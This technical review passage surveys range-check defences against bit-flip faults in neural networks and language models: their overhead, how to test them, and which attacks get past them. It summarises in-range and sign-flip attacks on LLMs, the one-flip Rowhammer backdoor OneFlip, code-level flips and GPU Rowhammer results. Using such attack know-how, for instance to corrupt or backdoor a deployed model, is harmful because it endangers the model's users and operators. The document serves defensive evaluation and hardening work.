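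For the language models, Sun and colleagues repeated each timing 1,000 times. Generating an answer took 1.35 to 6.4 seconds, and FT2 added 32.5 to 127.5 milliseconds. If the smallest increase came from an answer of 60 tokens, with 72 to 128 checked layers per token, each check took about 4 to 8 microseconds. Starting any small operation on a GPU takes about that long, so the comparisons may account for very little of the overhead. Fusing each check into the preceding layer could then remove most of the overhead.

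Sun and colleagues say that checking every linear layer would take nearly twice as much time. They presumably mean twice FT2's overhead and not twice the total run time, since FT2 already checks at least half of these layers. The 5.61% overhead they quote for MaxiMals comes from its designers' tests, because its code isn't public and Sun and colleagues could not time it themselves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that FT2 is faster.

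FT2 sets no bounds on the first token. *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes generating that token twice, which adds 3.37% to the time before it appears.

### One bound per layer, channel or neuron

For the same VGG16 layer, storing only upper bounds in FP32 would take this much memory:

| One bound for each | Number of bounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 1 | 4 bytes |
| Channel | 64 | 256 bytes |
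| Neuron | 3,211,264 | 12.8 MB |

The layer has only 36,864 weights, so its neuron bounds would take 87 times as much memory as its weights. Across all of VGG16, which has most of its weights in fully connected layers, neuron bounds would add about 10%. Ghavami and colleagues measured smaller increases for FitAct, partly because they used 32 × 32 pixel images. Larger images produce more activations in a convolutional layer but leave the number of weights unchanged.

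ProAct avoids most of this overhead. With one bound for each of 512 neurons in the last hidden layer and one for each of 14 other layers, it would store 526 bounds, or about 2 KB. Bounds for each channel also take little memory, so the better argument against them is the extra profiling data they need.

### Checking weights at load or at every use

The convolution in the VGG16 layer uses each weight at 50,176 positions in the image. Checking each weight once per image takes 73,728 comparisons, about 0.002% of the layer's operations, while checking it before every multiplication would double the operation count.

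In a fully connected layer, each weight is used in only one multiply-add per input, so checking each weight even once per input doubles the number of operations. The same is true of a language model generating text for one user. Running time should increase by less, because the processor often spends much of that time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

Checking weights only when the model loads adds almost no overhead at run time, but it misses every later flip, including those from Rowhammer. A compromise is to scan the weights at intervals. A model with 7 billion FP16 weights occupies 14 GB, which a GPU that reads 2,000 GB per second can scan in 7 milliseconds. One scan a minute would take about 0.01% of the GPU's time, but a corrupted weight could affect outputs for up to a minute.

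Dedicated comparators could check every weight without adding much time. Abumandour suggested adding them to the chip, along with registers for the bounds and logic to clear the top exponent bit, but did not explore the design in detail. Ko and colleagues designed such hardware for RangeGuard. With 4-bit labels in BF16, it compares 16 values with 16 ranges at once, which takes 256 small comparators. The version with 2-bit labels needs 64.

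The larger version takes up 11,100 square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process, and the smaller one takes up 5,000. The larger version has about 87,600 transistors, less than a millionth of the 208 billion in a modern GPU. A GPU would probably need a copy for each memory channel, but even 500 copies would add only about 0.02% to its transistor count. Giving every tensor its own range map would take much more area, and Ko and colleagues found that one shared map was good enough at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵.

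RangeGuard adds one clock cycle to each memory read. In simulations of 11 general computing workloads, none of them a language model, this slowed even the most memory-intensive workload by less than 0.05%. RangeGuard needs no extra memory because it reuses the existing check bits, but those bits can then no longer correct errors exactly in the protected regions.

### Preparation

Chen and colleagues added Ranger to seven of their finished networks in 1 to 22 seconds each on a laptop, and to VGG16 in 320 seconds. Profiling VGG16 took about an hour. ReLUMax, the method of Iurada and colleagues, needs no separate profiling run because it records its bounds during training.

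Language models take much longer to profile. With 20% of the training data, Sun and colleagues needed between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an A100, and up to 36.7 hours on the newer H100. FT2 avoids this step, but whether the time saved matters depends on how many GPUs run the model. An overhead of 3.42% adds up to 217.5 hours in about nine months on one GPU in constant use, but in less than seven hours on 1,000 GPUs. For a large fleet, run-time overhead therefore matters more than profiling time, unless the model changes often.

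Threshold searches can take even longer. The 21,000 passes calculated earlier for a seven-layer network using Hoang and colleagues' method would take almost six hours at one second per pass, or about two weeks at one minute per pass.

The time needed to train the bounds varies widely. FitAct took at most 21 minutes on small images. ProAct's layer-by-layer schedule requires 330 passes through the training data for a network with 15 bounded layers. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) passes the weights through a saturating function and describes a shorter form of retraining that takes only a few passes through the data instead of hundreds. The network still has to apply the function whenever it uses the weights.

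### Duplication and triple redundancy

Running a network twice and comparing the results detects most faults in computed values, and a third run allows a majority vote to correct them. However, the extra runs can take too long. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a self-driving car has 33 milliseconds to process each camera frame, and its object detector takes 25.5. Two consecutive runs would take 51 milliseconds and three would take 76.5. One run with Ranger, which has a measured overhead of 2.4%, would take about 26 milliseconds. Running the copies on separate chips would avoid the delay but require more hardware and power.

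Duplicating every operation can add much less time than a second full run would. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) runs each operation of language-model training twice, but it uses idle GPU time and calculations that training often repeats anyway to save memory. Because the method depends on features of training, its low overhead doesn't carry over to inference. *FT-Transformer* (2025) protects attention during inference by building error checks into a single fused attention kernel, and reports speeds up to 7.56 times those of traditional methods.

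| Method | Added cost | Who reports the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 0.53% more operations, 2.4% more time | Its designers, Chen and colleagues |
| Triple redundancy for a whole network | 200% | Chen and colleagues, designers of a competing method |
| Duplication of the most vulnerable parts | 30% | Chen and colleagues, designers of a competing method |
| The 2017 range detector, with a rerun after each alarm | 74.48% | Chen and colleagues, who rebuilt the method themselves |
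| Duplicated training (SpareTrain) | 3% to 14% | Its designers, Park and colleagues |
| Fault-tolerant attention | 13.9% on average | Its designers, in *FT-Transformer* |

The figure for triple redundancy is simple arithmetic, but the one for the 2017 detector depends on how well Chen and colleagues rebuilt it. Their comparison also overstates Ranger's protection. They credit Ranger with covering 97.05% of harmful faults, which matches the reduction in SDC rate for the six classifiers alone. For the two steering models, the reduction was about 90%. They put coverage at 100% for triple redundancy and about 60% for selective duplication.

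Redundancy adds little run time and memory when it covers only a small part of the model. Keeping three copies of the high-precision parameters in INT8 networks added 0.3% to the run time in Abumandour's tests, and the extra copies took up 3.7% of the model's size on average and 8.2% at most.

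## Testing against random faults and against an attacker who knows the bounds

Range checks can work almost perfectly against random faults and still fail against an attacker, so each case needs its own test. Testers can estimate how often random faults get past the checks by injecting a sample of them. Random sampling will almost never find the most damaging flip that gets past the checks, so testing against an attacker requires searching for that flip.

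### A procedure for random faults

1. Write down the fault model. State the number format, which memory or operations the faults hit, how many bits flip at once, how long a fault lasts and whether ECC is on. Define a harmful result, such as a changed top label or a steering error of more than 15 degrees.
2. Test stored weights and computed values separately. A weight fault should stay in place for a whole set of inputs, and a fault in a computed value should last for one run. Include biases, scale factors and the stored bounds.
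3. Include the last layer. Ranger's tests left it out, although Chai and colleagues later found it the most vulnerable layer in language models. *TFL* needed only 3 to 14 flips, all in that layer, to make three language models give chosen false answers to two questions.
4. Inject the same faults with and without the checks, so that any difference comes from the checks and not from luck.
5. Test several bit error rates, from the rate expected of the hardware up to the one at which the protected model fails. At low rates, many runs contain no fault. At 10⁻⁹, for example, about two thirds of runs on a BF16 ResNet-50 would test nothing, so count only the runs with a flip.
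6. Test every bit position equally often, then weight the results to get the overall rate. Purely random flips in FP32 hit the top exponent bit only once in 32 times.
7. Report the worst run, the number of runs and the share that fell below a minimum accuracy, as well as the mean. In the INT8 test of OPT-125M described earlier, 26 of 500 trials ended in collapse. A test with only ten trials would have missed every such collapse 59% of the time.

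### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 3,000 independent trials produce no silent data corruption. The true SDC rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 3,000 trials fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If 10 of the 3,000 trials fail, the estimated rate is 0.33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16% to 0.61%.

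The limit on the rate of harmful flips is much weaker for any single bit position. Of 3,000 random flips in FP32, about 94 hit the top exponent bit. If none of those is harmful, up to 3% of all flips in that bit could still be.

The formula also assumes independent trials, but repeated faults on the same input are not independent. The Ranger evaluation used only ten inputs per network. Cutting a faulty value back to its bound leaves a moderate error, which changes the label on some inputs and not others. For example, a clear photograph of a dog may keep its label under every fault, while a blurred one that the network barely recognizes may lose it under many. Injecting thousands more faults on the clear photograph would not show how often faults change the label of the blurred one.

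Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each input receives *m* faults and the outcomes of two faults on the same input have a correlation of ρ, the trials are worth only

total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 faults on each of ten inputs and a correlation of 0.01, the 30,000 trials are worth about 970. With a correlation of 0.05, they are worth about 200. Adding more faults per input barely helps, because the result can never exceed 10/ρ.

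A test on ten inputs can also miss a whole class of fragile inputs. If 10% of the inputs in service were fragile, a random sample of ten would contain none of them 35% of the time. Even if all ten prove robust, the fragile share of all inputs could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ranger's sample was not random, since it contained only inputs that the network handled correctly.

Testing 3,000 different inputs with one fault each is better than testing 3,000 faults on one input, and it takes the same number of runs. For stored weights, the pattern of flips has to vary too. Running one corrupted model on 10,000 images measures that model's accuracy well, but it provides only one sample of the effect of random flips.

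### In-range flips

An SDC rate averages over many possible flips, but an attacker needs only one that works. If the bounds on a layer's weights are −1 and 1, flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, which passes the check. The bounds do limit the damage, because an in-range flip can't change a weight by more than the width of the range, here 2. But a change within that limit can still be large for a weight of 0.5, especially if the weight multiplies a large activation.

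In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested how much such flips can harm seven language models. They allowed only flips that kept the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. In BF16, a single flip reduced every model's measured accuracy to zero on both MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, and SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative. The table shows how many single flips they found that each pushed MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

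| Model | MMLU accuracy before the attack, BF16 | Harmful single flips found, BF16 | Harmful single flips found, INT8 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 38 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 22 | None |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 52 | 2 |

INT8 weights gave an attacker fewer bits to target. But when Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in the biases and normalization parameters, which stay in floating point, a single flip was enough for the attack to succeed against every model on both tests.

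Each accuracy of zero comes from the best of three attack runs, measured on 100 examples. By the formula above, no correct answers in 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 3%. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, flips chosen on MMLU also reduced accuracy on other tasks, to zero on SST-2 and arithmetic problems, and to 32% and 41% on easy science questions.

Random testing would almost certainly have missed these flips. The Llama model has about 128 billion bits, and Guo and colleagues found 52 harmful ones. The probability that 3,000 random flips would include any of those 52 is less than one in 800,000. The model probably has more than 52 harmful bits, but it would need vastly more for a random test to be likely to hit one.

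Staying in range also barely hinders the attacker. When Guo and colleagues ran an older attack on an FP32 model without the range limit, a numerical error stopped it after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%. With the limit, the same attack reduced accuracy to 1% in 13 flips. Huge values can crash the program, which draws attention, so an attacker has reason to avoid them even without bounds.

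Checking weights against the layer's minimum and maximum cannot catch any of these flips, because the attack uses only flips that keep each weight within that range. A bound on activations might catch some of them, but Guo and colleagues did not test one. Extra protection for one part of the model is not enough either. Many of the harmful flips in the Llama model were in one down projection near the input, but when Guo and colleagues excluded that projection, they still found 18 harmful flips elsewhere.

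*TFL* applies the same range limit but aims for a narrower effect. After three flips in BF16, Qwen3-8B named the wrong first president of the United States and the wrong highest mountain but still solved 85% of a set of arithmetic problems. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such an attack, whereas a model that scores zero is easy to notice.

### Chosen sign flips

Flipping a weight's sign doesn't change its magnitude, so a symmetric bound never catches it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) measured the effect of chosen sign flips on 48 ImageNet classifiers. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 43 of the models, and two flips removed 99.8% of it in ResNet-50. Random sign flips were far less harmful, and in many of the models even 100,000 did not consistently reduce accuracy.

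Other kinds of model were also vulnerable. One sign flip reduced the average precision of the object detector Mask R-CNN from 0.38 to 0.01. Two flips reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%.

Asymmetric bounds catch a few sign flips. If a layer's weights run from −0.3 to 0.8, flipping the sign of 0.7 gives −0.7, which is out of range. This is a good reason to store the true minimum and maximum instead of one symmetric limit, but it helps little in the many layers whose weights are nearly symmetric around zero.

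Galil and colleagues propose guarding the sign bits of the most critical weights with extra copies or an error-correcting code. They tested this against Rakin and colleagues' attack with up to ten flips. The table shows the average share of the original accuracy that each network lost.

| Network | No weights guarded | About 0.001% guarded | About 1% guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
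| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |

According to the paper's text, guarding 1% of the weights stops the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. For the other three networks, guarding these weights is an effective, low-overhead addition to bounds. Anyone adopting it should repeat the test with an attacker who knows which weights are guarded and targets only the others.

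### A one-bit backdoor

Tol and colleagues needed dozens of bit flips to install a backdoor in an INT8 network. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneFlip, which needs a single flip in an FP32 network. On four image datasets, the backdoored networks assigned the attacker's label to 99.6% of triggered images on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06%.

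Whether the flip stays in range depends on how the defender sets the bound. OneFlip changes a weight in the last layer to a value that always lies between 1 and 2, such as from 0.75 to 1.5 in the paper's example. Weights usually lie between about −1 and 1. If the largest weight in the last layer is 0.8, a bound at 0.8 catches every such flip. A single range for the whole model would probably miss them, because other parameters are often larger than 1.

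The defense also depends on how it replaces an out-of-range weight. Abumandour's repair, which clears the top exponent bit, does nothing here because that bit is already 0. Saturation works well if the flip changed 0.75 to 1.5, because it sets the weight to 0.8. But if the flip changed 0.07 to 1.12, saturation leaves the weight at about 11 times its original value, which might preserve part of the backdoor. Zeroing is safer, and losing one weight should have little effect on the network.

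A bound on activations might also help, because the trigger works by producing an unusually large activation just before the last layer. OneFlip's tests included neither kind of bound, so this reasoning still needs to be tested. It also applies only to floating-point models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantized models, where almost every flip stays in range.

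### Altered bounds and altered code

The bounds are also stored in memory, so a bit flip can change them. This can do more harm than a flip in a weight, because one bound often applies to a whole layer. The table shows the effect of single flips on an FP32 upper bound of 10, with a lower bound of 0 and saturation computed as min(max(*x*, 0), upper bound).

| Bit that flips | Upper bound becomes | Effect |
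|---|---|---|
| Sign | −10 | Every activation in the layer becomes −10 |
| Exponent, place value 128 (top) | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁸ | Every activation becomes practically 0 |
| Exponent, 64 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | The check misses all but the most extreme values |
| Mantissa, top bit | 14 | The check is slightly looser |

If the bound is between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit usually gives NaN, and PyTorch's current clamp function would then turn the whole layer into NaN.

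The literature seems to contain no direct tests of deliberate tampering with bounds. The nearest evidence comes from *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that flipping bits in the header or metadata of language models stored as .gguf files reduced accuracy to zero, perhaps because the program could no longer read the file correctly. This is weak evidence about bounds, but it shows that the few numbers describing a model can matter as much as the weights.

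Bounds are easy to protect if there is only one pair per layer. The program can keep three copies of each bound, as Abumandour does with high-precision parameters, and check that the lower bound is below the upper one. Bounds for every neuron take far more memory, so a checksum may suit them better than extra copies.

An attacker can also change the program instead of the weights or bounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, studied 16 neural networks compiled into standalone programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in the code of each. On real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a classifier to guessing, and quantized models were no safer. The attacker needed to know the network's structure, which is often public, but not its weights.

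Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, likewise disabled models with one flip in the code that runs them. They report that their attack evades all known defences, because those defences protect the model rather than the code. A weight check does not read the program's instructions, so it cannot detect such a flip. An activation check detects it only if the altered code produces out-of-range values, and an attacker could also alter the check's own instructions.

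### How realistic the flips are

An attacker cannot flip just any bit, because Rowhammer affects only certain memory cells. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that these cells differ so much between chips that a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another. The OneFlip paper reports 22,918 usable cells on two computers, while *TFL* reports about 5.5 million on its test machine. *SBFA*, by Guo and colleagues, describes no attack on real memory, so it shows what a flip would do but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

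The threat to GPUs has grown quickly. In 2025, GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, reported only eight flips on an A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. A year later, GPUThor, also by Lin and colleagues, reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Even at the highest rate, only about one bit in 23,000 can flip, but an attacker with dozens of suitable target bits has a much better chance of finding one that can.

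The newer method caused no flips on the tested cards with HBM (the memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. This is reassuring because most large language models usually run on GPUs with HBM. It does not prove that these GPUs are safe, since workstation cards also looked fairly safe in 2025.

On the A6000, ECC still stops attacks on weights that rely on one flip, such as OneFlip. It protects data in groups of 16 bytes, each holding eight BF16 weights, and can repair one flipped bit per group. If two bits flip in the same group, ECC cannot repair them, and the GPU stops all running programs and needs a reset, although programs can go on using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds. Three flips in a group can pass as a repaired error and leave the data silently wrong.

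With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 unrepairable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of the A6000's memory. An attacker could therefore crash the card about once an hour, but changing a chosen weight without being detected would be much harder.

The greater danger is that an attacker may not need to target the weights. The exploits in GPUThor corrupt page tables, which determine what memory a program may access. Lin and colleagues gained access to arbitrary memory on the ECC-protected card after four days of preparation and less than two minutes of attack, then used that access to take control of the host computer. An attacker with that access can rewrite the weights, the bounds and the program, so no range check would help.

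### What bounds still achieve against an attacker

Supporters of range restriction can argue that bounds remove the easiest flips and force the attacker to know the weights, and the evidence supports much of this. Without bounds, an attacker hardly needs to choose which weight to attack. Galil and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6% accuracy. A tight bound would catch nearly all such flips. Random sign flips, which a bound cannot catch, did much less harm, and the same model still had 70% accuracy after 27 of them. An attacker who faces bounds therefore has to find rare and specific bits. The attacks in *SBFA*, *TFL* and OneFlip all assume full access to the weights. Li and colleagues call the practical risk of OneFlip low, partly because companies often keep their models confidential and the attacker has to run a program on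 the same machine.

This argument is strongest for a confidential floating-point model. It is weak for models that anyone can download, including all seven in the *SBFA* tests. Keeping the bounds secret would not protect those models, because anyone with the weights can find each layer's minimum and maximum weights and estimate the activation bounds by running the model. The attack on compiled code requires no knowledge of the weights, and Abumandour's random flips in high-precision parameters required only knowledge of the network's architecture.

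In a good test of a set of bounds, the attacker knows the weights, the bounds and the replacement rule, and can flip bits in the biases, scale factors and bounds as well as the weights. The tester runs published attacks on the protected model and plots accuracy and attack success against the number of flips, with and without the checks. The attacker's knowledge can greatly change the result. For weight reconstruction, it raised the success rate from 33% to 94%. Even if an attack fails, a better one may succeed with fewer flips.

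Bounds should be combined with defences that protect exact values. ECC is the first to add, although on GDDR6 cards it takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Administrators should watch its error counters, because a sudden rise in corrected errors can be a sign of a Rowhammer attack. Storing three copies of the bounds, biases and scale factors protects these small but sensitive numbers. Regular checksums of the weights, bounds and program code can detect in-range flips, provided that the reference values are stored where the attacker cannot write. If a checksum fails, the system should reload everything. An attacker can still do harm between checks, so the most valuable step for a sensitive model is to keep untrusted programs off the machine that runs it.
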